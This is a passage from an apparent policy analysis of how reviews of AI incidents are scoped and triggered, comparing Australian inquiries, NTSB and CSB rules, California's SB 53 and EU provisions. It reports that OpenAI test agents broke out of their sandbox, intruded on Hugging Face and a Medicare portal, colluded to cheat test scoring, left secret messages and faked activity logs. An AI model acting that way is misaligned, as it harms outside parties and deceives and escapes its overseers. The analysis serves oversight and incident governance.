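The government does not appear to have published any findings from the review by early December. Much of what the public knows about the official response comes from the tabled emails, which the minister for government services released at Senator Fatima Payman's request. On 10 November, the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Reporting requirements were the first item in the review's terms. The review may well have influenced the announcement, but nobody outside government can check the reasoning without a published report.

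### Two broader Australian mandates

Broad terms might seem to solve the problem of a missing question, since they rule out less. South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, which began work on 1 October, shows that a mandate can be broad and still exclude the incident that people are talking about. Its three commissioners must report by 1 July 2027. Mondaq's *South Australia’s AI Royal Commission* summarizes the seven areas in its final terms:

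- productivity, innovation and economic growth
- the social benefits of AI and protection from its risks
- the laws and policies needed for safe development and use
- jobs and workplace practices
- schools, vocational training and higher education
- simpler regulation for businesses in the state
- public services, including health

The terms exclude matters that are mainly the federal government's responsibility, including national security, cybersecurity, critical national infrastructure and copyright. This avoids duplicating federal work, which is sensible for a state commission with a budget of up to A$3 million, but it also prevents the commission from examining the Medicare breach. If an AI agent broke into a South Australian hospital's computers, it would be less clear whether the commission could examine the incident, because state public services are in scope but cybersecurity is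 not. The terms could have settled this by stating that the commission may examine the effects of cyber incidents on state services.

The terms are less clear about data centers. In August, Wright and Guma (2026) expected them to cover AI infrastructure, including its demands on water and the electricity grid. Mondaq points out that the final terms do not mention it, and Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* reports that the scope does not extend to it. But omitting a subject is a weaker limit than expressly excluding it. A witness could argue that an electricity shortage is a barrier to economic growth from AI, and growth is in scope. When drafters drop a subject that the public has been told to expect, they should record the decision and the reason in the terms.

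The state designed the commission to propose policies for the future, which Wright and Guma contrasted with looking back at events from a legal perspective. Nobody should expect the commission to explain an incident, and its terms would poorly suit a body that had to.

The federal Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had a mandate at least as broad, and it did reach the breach. Both houses voted to establish it on 20 August. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 areas of inquiry within a general task to examine AI's economic, legal, security and social dimensions, including the adequacy of existing laws, data sovereignty, and the use of Australian creative work to train models. The opposition had proposed the committee, and the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*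 also listed national security and living standards among the committee's subjects.

At the time of the vote, OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach but had not told the Australian government, so the members of Parliament who approved the terms could not have asked about it by name. Because the terms covered security and the adequacy of the law, the committee could still question OpenAI at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon apologized there, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said OpenAI had learned to inform those affected even when it had only partial information. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

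This is an advantage of breadth, since narrower terms would have needed an amendment first. But the committee had to cover 13 areas and deliver its final report by 30 November, just over three months after the vote. Submissions were due by 14 September, ten days before the public learned of the breach, so most people with something to say about it would have missed the deadline.

The committee's recommendations reflect its wide remit. Six days after the hearing, its chair and deputy chair wrote to Albanese recommending independent safety audits and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The final report made 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman summarizes as ranging from a licensing system for data centers to payments for copyright holders. Those on frontier AI would place evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. The committee also wanted to bar regulators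 from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. That would make it easier for a company to be candid with a later review.

These are proposals for future rules. Somebody would have had to examine the agent's records to establish why it behaved as it did, and a public hearing with a company executive is a poor substitute. A broad committee can determine that an incident deserves investigation and press the company for a public answer, but the investigation needs its own terms of reference.

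### What METR and Redwood could examine

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had much narrower terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to understand independently how the models had behaved. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was Redwood's chief scientist. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

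A question about behavior and reasoning produced findings that a technical timeline would probably have missed. In Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and some of them spent days working together to cheat the test's scoring. One agent refused to take part. Comparing that agent with those that joined in could help researchers prevent similar incidents.

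The review focused on a shorter period than its stated dates suggest. The version of the report on Redwood's website gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident's period as 7 to 13 July, and noze reports that most of the work concerned that week. The scope excluded earlier episodes during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

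The investigators therefore could not determine whether training had taught the agents to behave this way, which may be the most important question for preventing a repeat. To answer this and the other questions on METR's list, investigators would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, according to The Decoder. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, and interviews with staff. Even with full access, the three investigators could hardly have done all of that in their six days at OpenAI.

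The scope also excluded the Medicare breach, which took place about a week before the earliest date it covered. OpenAI had documented that breach two weeks before the investigators published their report. An investigator studying why OpenAI's agents broke into one organization would want to know that an OpenAI agent had recently broken into another, even though nothing public suggests that the two breaches had the same cause. Terms of reference can require the company to disclose any similar event that it discovers while the review is open, even if it happened outside the main period.

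Critics complained about OpenAI more than about the investigators. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has, and suggested that legislation might have to force companies to accept this after incidents above a set level of severity. This is only one reader's comment, but GovAI, in more measured terms, also criticized the limited scope.

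OpenAI could fairly reply that a wider investigation would have taken longer and that the law did not oblige it to let anyone in. The narrow scope also did less harm than it might have, because the report stated its dates at the top. The report also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. That assurance is useful, but a passage that is unimportant to conclusions about the agents' behavior can still matter to someone asking about their training.

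A bigger weakness was that OpenAI planned to release the terms only with the findings, so outsiders had no chance to suggest a better question. One of the investigators wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence that the team began a week before OpenAI revealed key details in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Australia published the terms of its rapid review at the start, so critics could see immediately that they left out OpenAI's conduct. A company could publish its terms on the day it hires an investigator. It could also let the investigator ask for a wider scope and publish any refusal.

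### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a minister wants an independent review of the Medicare breach and proposes this question:

*How did the incident happen, and did those involved respond appropriately?*

Investigators could answer with almost anything. "How" might mean the flaw in the portal or the training of the model, "those involved" might leave out the government, and "appropriately" has no standard to measure against. A drafter could replace it with three questions:

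1. *What was the agent told to do, what did it do on the portal, and had any earlier training or evaluation run shown similar behavior?*
2. *When did OpenAI first hold evidence of the breach, who in the company learned of it and when, and what accounts for the time it took to notify Services Australia?*
3. *From the arrival of OpenAI's email until the Prime Minister's office was told, who held the information at each stage, and did any existing rule require them to pass it on sooner?*

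The panel would need the agent's transcripts and OpenAI's training logs to answer the first question, the company's internal messages for the second, and government emails, many of which are already public, for the third. Answering the second would also test OpenAI's explanation, reported by ITPro, that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". The third question refers to existing rules instead of using the word "appropriately". If no rule applied, the panel could report that as a finding, and the government would know what rule it had to write.

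## Concrete triggers: listing the events that count

The three questions about the Medicare breach would matter only after someone had opened a review. A concrete trigger lists in advance the events or thresholds that should lead to one. American transport and chemical investigators have long used such lists, and their rules show how much detail a list needs to be usable quickly.

### Two established boards

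The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) bases its aviation work on a definition of an aircraft accident. It appears in the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), part of the online edition of federal regulations. An accident is an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft that meets two conditions:

- It takes place between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft.
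- Somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, or the aircraft receives substantial damage.

The rules also define the terms used in that definition. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. Serious injuries include any that require more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week of the injury, and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. Substantial damage affects the aircraft's strength or the way it flies, and would normally require a major repair. Dented skin, damaged tires and the failure of a single engine do not count. With these definitions, an airline manager with no legal training can decide within minutes whether an event is an accident.

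The boarding condition shows how a definition can go out of date. Nobody boards a drone, so the rules now have a separate definition for unmanned aircraft, which covers the time from switching the system on for a flight to switching it off. Similarly, an AI trigger that applied only after a model's release would have missed both of OpenAI's breaches, which involved unreleased models.

Operators must also notify the NTSB of certain serious incidents that fall short of an accident. The list includes:

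- a fire in flight
- a malfunction of the flight controls
- a required crew member who becomes too ill or injured to do the job
- the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft
- a collision-avoidance warning that the crew must obey to avert a substantial risk of collision
- an airliner that lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway

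Many of these events hurt nobody. The operator must notify the board immediately of an accident or a listed incident, and must keep all relevant records until the board releases them. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require a company to preserve evidence only after an emergency order. The operator must also file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for the less serious listed incidents it must do so only if the board asks.

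The duty to notify the board is separate from the board's duty to investigate. The board's governing statute requires it to investigate aircraft accidents within its authority, or have someone else do so, in whatever detail the board prescribes. For highway accidents, the duty covers only those that "the Board selects", presumably because road crashes are too common for any other rule to work. In the edition issued by the government's publishing office (GPO, 2011), a railroad accident qualified if it killed someone, caused substantial property damage or involved a passenger train. The board can also investigate cases that it judges catastrophic or recurring, according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Responsibility of the NTSB*.

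A duty to investigate every listed accident could overwhelm a board in a year with many accidents. The NTSB can manage its workload by choosing how much detail each case needs. If it fails to carry out a required investigation, it must list the accident in a report to Congress and explain why (CustomsMobile reproduces the provision). An AI board should also have to report and explain the required investigations it doesn't carry out, because this would make it much harder to drop an embarrassing case quietly.

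The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which Congress created in 1990, has a shorter trigger. CSB's *Legislative Authority* sets out its duty to investigate any accidental release of chemicals "resulting in a fatality, serious injury or substantial property damages". That wording doesn't define "serious" or "substantial".

Congress had told the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to write a rule on reporting releases, but the rule, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (CSB, 2020), took effect only in March 2020. It defines a serious injury as one that leads to death or a hospital admission, and substantial property damage as an estimated $1 million or more. The site's owner or operator must report within eight hours of the release or, if it has already told the National Response Center, which receives reports of chemical spills, pass on the reference number. It can correct its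 report within 30 days without penalty, which is sensible because early estimates of damage are often wrong.

The CSB expected the rule to cover about 200 releases a year, according to *Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Rule on Release Reporting* in the trade publication GAWDA Media. Anyone drafting an AI trigger should make a similar estimate before choosing a threshold, because a board with ten investigators needs a different list of events from one with a hundred.

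The CSB's rule leaves a gap because it doesn't require anyone to report a release that causes no injury or damage, such as a large cloud of toxic gas that the wind carries over empty fields. The NTSB's list of incidents avoids this gap. For example, an airline must call the NTSB if its plane lands on a taxiway, even if no one is hurt.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, lists the events that count as a "critical safety incident." Frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report any such incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the reports, but the law doesn't create a board to investigate the incidents.

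AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Starting the clock at discovery makes sense for software because a breach, unlike a chemical explosion, can go unnoticed for weeks. But it also gives developers with poor monitoring more time to report. The report can be very short. It must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

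Much depends on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
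- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs, or alternative conditions. An event that meets any one of them is reportable.

| Limb | What it requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
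| Model weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
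| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the size of the harm kept the incident outside the catastrophe limb. The agents did two of the three things on the law's list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The law also counts intangible property, so the loss of data could count toward the total damage.

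The loss-of-control trigger has a similar problem. Hundreds of agents breaking out of a test and into another company is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but the definition hardly matters here, because the trigger applies only when someone is hurt, and nobody was.

Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits it into three elements and finds each uncertain.

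The first element is whether the models deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence became stronger on 26 August, when METR and Redwood published their findings. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), published by the news site Mission Local.

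The second element is the exception for tests, which covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena thought that the exception arguably did not apply. Their reading fits the wording better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception also applies only to the deception limb, so a developer could not use it to avoid reporting a test that killed someone.

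The third element, that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far from a mass-casualty event. One could reply that risk concerns what might happen next, and that if agents will work together to attack a software company, that is some evidence of what they might do to a hospital. But SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer can call almost any increase immaterial.

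The state accepted that the incident fell outside the law. At a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". His reading of the text was defensible given what the public knew then, but he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published the evidence that bears most directly on deception.

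This order of events illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. The state needs a report to learn whether a model deceived its developer, but the duty to report depends on whether it did. The gap also extends beyond California, because Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way.

### The argument over California's threshold

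Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut down their models, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He also said that critics had been wrong to call the risks it addressed science fiction.

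In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. But his 2025 description of the bill was broader than the law that passed. A press release on the California State Senate website listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents. Under the final text, a cyberattack without deception counts only if it causes a catastrophe, and a loss of control only if it injures someone. KQED reports that the bill became weaker to overcome industry resistance, which may explain part of the difference.

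The case for the narrower law is that it asks little of developers and was therefore easier to pass. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law prescribes no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair concern, since AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins too, and reports about stolen passwords could overwhelm a state office. Newsom's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed.

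Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna said the federal government was the better place to regulate AI. His argument is about who should write the rules, not whether California's threshold was in the right place.

The light burden is also a reason to require reports for more events. Arnold and Llerena argue that when a report takes little effort, the law can require one for a wider range of events, and should save narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures. The NTSB's rules follow this pattern, with a telephone call for a long list of incidents and a full investigation for far fewer. SB 53, by contrast, sets a catastrophe-level threshold even though the report it requires can be very short.

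In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to widen its law by requiring monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

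According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* questions whether this was a reversal. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53 by name.

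The proposal would remove the need to wait for an injury, and the word "could" would cover some failed intrusions. But OpenAI's definition closely matches what its agents had just done to Hugging Face, and it would exclude an agent that shut down a factory without reading any confidential files. A duty to monitor is also weaker than a duty to report, so California would need to add a reporting duty for the state to learn what the monitoring found.

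### Three other definitions

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
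- serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold is much lower than California's for a catastrophe, since one death is enough. The definition also includes harms that leave no physical damage, such as an automated hiring system that unlawfully rejects older applicants. But each outcome must occur, so a model that escapes and does no damage falls outside the definition. The word "irreversible" could also exclude a long power cut that engineers eventually fix. OpenAI notified the EU's authorities of the Hugging Face incident, though it is unclear whether the definition covers it. The incident might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data.

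**Moran's bill.** Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, also drafted the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill whose text is dated 23 June 2026. It came before the Hugging Face incident but would cover it more easily than SB 53 does. A developer would have seven days to report any of the following after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one had occurred:

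1. A model behaves as if it is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems.
2. Someone steals or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or makes a credible attempt to steal them, or the model itself appears to be trying to transfer them without permission.
3. A model could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, on a scale that seriously threatens national security or public safety.
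4. A model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or safety.
5. A model could give people materially more ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
6. One of the events above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.
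7. Something else happens that the Secretary of Commerce has added to the list by regulation.

None of the first six items requires anyone to suffer harm. The first has an exception for tests, but it is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer could use it only if the behavior came solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model was not in production, and the behavior did not indicate what the model would do in real use. OpenAI might have argued that a hacking test is designed to produce unauthorized access, but it would have had more difficulty arguing that the test's design explained an attack on a company outside the test.

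The bill's weakness is that its list would apply to nobody until the Secretary decided which models and developers the bill covered. The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to do so.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It reportedly has four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. The deception trigger excludes tests designed to produce that behavior. The deadline is 72 hours.

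The triggers resemble those in SB 53, but they don't require a loss of control or access to weights to injure someone. That change alone would probably bring the Hugging Face incident into scope, depending on what "loss of control" means. A developer could argue that it kept control if its staff could still switch the agents off. If the sponsors want every escape from a test environment to count, they should say so in the definition.

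The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, including SB 53. It reportedly grants no power to investigate the incidents companies report, so a review board would still need its own mandate.

### Harm, conduct and capability

These definitions mix triggers based on what happened to people or property, what a system did, and what a system could do. The type of trigger affects how early a review can start.

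| Basis | Example | What it can detect early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The CSB's $1 million of property damage | The first accident in what could become a series | Escapes and intrusions that do little damage, and harm that emerges slowly |
| Conduct | A model gains unauthorized access to a system | Dangerous behavior before anyone is hurt | People misusing a model that does as they ask, and behavior that nobody observes |
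| Capability | A model could materially help someone build a biological weapon | Danger before any incident, and possibly before release | Accidents with less capable models, and weak security at the developer |

*Harm* is the easiest to check from outside. A hospital knows whether it admitted a patient, and an insurer can estimate the damage to a building. The loss is harder to estimate when an AI agent copies a company's files, because it depends on what happens to the files later. A trigger based only on harm can also add little new information. As Arnold and Llerena observe, the government and the public would find out about a disaster with mass casualties without a report.

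*Conduct* is a better basis for reviewing incidents in which agents act on their own, because it identifies a specific event while there may still be time to prevent a worse one. But it can produce too many cases. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Read literally, the first item on Moran's list might require a report each time a model tried to deceive an evaluator in a test meant to measure something else. A drafter can reduce the number by requiring that the conduct affect a system outside the test or continue after an instruction to stop.

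Triggers based on conduct also require someone to interpret what the model was doing. Unauthorized access leaves records that an investigator can check against a list of permissions. Deception is harder to establish because it seems to depend on what the model intended. Where possible, a trigger should name the observable act, such as altering a log, and leave intent to the review.

A *capability* trigger gives the earliest warning, but it doesn't identify a particular incident. A model that can help with serious cyberattacks keeps that ability, and its successor probably has it too. The trigger would eventually apply to every leading model, so it would stop helping a board choose between cases. It is more useful for deciding which models need a risk assessment. An incident board might use it only to prioritize cases involving the most capable models.

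The theft of model weights doesn't fit well under any of these headings, because the model may have done nothing and the damage may come months later. The simplest solution is to list it separately, as Moran's bill does, without requiring that anyone be hurt.

### The case for lists, and near misses

The main advantage of a concrete trigger is certainty. A company that can be fined for failing to report should be able to tell when it must report. Moran's bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, which would be hard to justify if the duty to report depended on an official's later opinion of how serious an event was. A concrete trigger also lets the official on duty open a case without first asking a lawyer or a minister.

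Listing concrete triggers saves time when evidence may disappear. The CSB's eight-hour reporting deadline works because a plant manager can see that a worker has gone to hospital. If a company first had to decide whether an incident was "significant", that decision could take the full eight hours.

But listing a trigger does not always make it clear which events qualify. SB 53 lists deception as a trigger, yet lawyers could still argue at length over whether an event meets it. The NTSB's list works because it also specifies which broken bones count.

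Lists also offer some protection from political pressure. If the law requires a board to investigate every fatal accident of a certain kind, a minister cannot spare a friendly company by calling its accident unimportant. The protection is incomplete, since the Cyber Safety Review Board never reviewed SolarWinds even though its founding order named that case. Somebody outside the government must be able to object, and the NTSB's duty to explain missed investigations to Congress helps with this.

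A threshold can also protect a company. California's officials could describe the Hugging Face incident as below the threshold without having to say whether it was dangerous. A company that estimates its own damage can also keep an event off the list by putting the figure at $990,000 instead of the $1 million that triggers the CSB's rule. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting victims report as well. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents, although the office only has to review reports from developers.

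The more fundamental objection to lists is that people write them after a disaster, and the next one may be different. SB 53 covers incidents that injure people, cause enormous damage or involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It does not provide for an intrusion that was alarming mainly because of who carried it out. OpenAI's proposed amendment would cover that case but leave out others that are easy to imagine.

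The reply is that a list can include near misses. The NTSB's does, since it covers a collision-avoidance warning as well as a collision. Its authors did not have to predict exactly how two airliners might come to crash. They only had to recognize the moment when the usual separation between aircraft had failed. An AI list could work in the same way by naming the failure of a barrier, whatever happens afterwards:

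- An agent gains access to an outside computer system without authorization, even if it takes nothing.
- An agent reaches the internet from an environment that its developer meant to isolate.
- A model alters or deletes records of its own activity, except in a test designed to see whether it would.
- Somebody outside the company discovers or stops one of these events before the developer does.

The last item matters because it suggests that the developer's own monitoring failed. For example, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

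Moran's near-miss clause, by contrast, applies only if the developer's safeguards had nothing to do with preventing the event. This keeps the number of reports down and concentrates them on cases where a company was merely lucky. But a company could nearly always say that some safeguard had contributed. The clause would also exclude cases where a safeguard barely worked, such as an alarm that went off only after an agent had tried several outside systems, even though a board could learn from them. Using the failure of a listed barrier as the trigger avoids arguments about luck.

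A board could not investigate every near miss on such a list, and it shouldn't have to. Like the NTSB, it could require immediate notice and preserved records for all of them, but a full report only on request. The board would then choose which near misses to review, while the most serious events would trigger a review automatically. Even a good list will miss some unforeseen kinds of failure, which is the main argument for adding a judgement-based trigger.

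Companies also have to look harder for near misses than for accidents. A crash is hard to overlook, but an agent that briefly reaches the internet may leave only a few lines in a log. If the duty to report begins when the company notices an event, the company has a reason not to look closely. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if only an assessment can trigger a report. A list of near misses therefore needs to come with a minimum standard of monitoring, and OpenAI's proposal to California would help with this.

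## Broad and mixed triggers, and how they compare with lists

A broad trigger relies on judgement alone, while a mixed trigger adds judgement to a list so that it can also cover unforeseen events. Both depend heavily on the procedure for making that judgement, such as who makes it and whether they must give reasons.

### The significant cyber incident

American cyber policy uses a broad trigger. A presidential directive from 2016, PPD-41, defines a significant cyber incident as one that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to any of the following:

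- the national security interests, foreign relations or economy of the United States
- the public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety of the American people

Congress later put almost the same definition into the Homeland Security Act, but added that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines whether an incident meets it.

Two features of this test would suit AI incidents. The harm only has to be likely, so the government can act before anyone has measured the damage. The definition also covers a group of related incidents that together are likely to cause such harm, so several small intrusions by one developer's agents could qualify even if none would alone.

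The weakness of this test is that officials can defend almost any answer. One could say that the Hugging Face incident was not significant because it did little harm to the economy. Another could say that it was significant because it damaged public confidence, since senators from both parties demanded an explanation. The government tried to make the test more precise with a severity scale from 0 to 5, on which level 3 and above count as significant. But the scale describes level 3 as a likely demonstrable impact on much the same list of interests, so an official unsure about the definition will be just as unsure about the level.

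The bill that DHS proposed in 2023 for the Cyber Safety Review Board mentioned a significant cyber incident only as an example, so the definition of that term would neither have limited the Secretary nor required a review. The other example in the text CISA published is a formal declaration of a "significant incident" under another section of the Homeland Security Act. The government uses that declaration to release emergency funds when its ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. The need for emergency funds is a poor guide to which incidents deserve a review, because reviewers may learn as much from an intrusion that a small team stopped cheaply as from one that exhausted the budget.

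A drafter who wants to keep a test this broad can require the official to state in writing, within a fixed number of days, whether the incident was significant and why. The official could still reach a convenient answer, but could no longer avoid the question by saying nothing.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act gives a similar judgement to scientists. Its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect either of two things:

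- A general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The first ground is a broad trigger. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the panel has to identify a particular risk and could not send an alert about AI in general. Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, which are conditions of a system that could lead to an incident, from near misses and harm. The panel could send an alert about a hazard even if no incident or harm has occurred, whereas most of the lists in the previous section require an event.

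The second ground is partly concrete. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes this if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. An alert can lead to that designation, which brings further duties for the developer, including reporting serious incidents.

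The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Any panel member may start preparing an alert without a request from the Commission.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.
3. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point at the company.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can request information from the company, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures. Before it does any of these, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
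5. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office therefore has to make a decision, but it does not have to investigate, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The office can also delay the two-week deadline by asking for more information, since the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. This seems backwards, since closing a warning about a dangerous model matters more than refusing a document. The regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish also doesn't mention alerts. An alert might count as one of the listed "opinions or recommendations", but a drafter who wanted the public to see alerts would name them.

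The panel may also struggle to collect evidence for an alert. Only a member the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for a task can ask for a company's documents, and a third of the panel must authorize the request. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may have no rapporteur, and would then have to rely on public information or what they already know. Some members do know a good deal; according to the European Commission, the panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

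The European Commission had not announced any alert from the scientific panel by 25 November 2026, when it published *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel may have issued an alert that was not published.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

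The AI Office responded to the incidents in August 2026 by sending information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping their developers' control, and its members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

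The panel was able to influence the investigation without using its formal power because the AI Office already wanted to investigate. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant, but no such case has yet become public.

A broad trigger also doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court disagreed, the AI Office could lack the power to act even if the panel were right about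 the risk.

### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most fully developed mixed trigger. Its International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, once required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China in late 2002, it was not on the list because it was previously unknown. WHO's members adopted new regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007.

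**Notification.** The current regulations have three routes by which a government may have to notify WHO of an event:

- *Diseases that are always notifiable.* A government must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, or human influenza caused by a new subtype.
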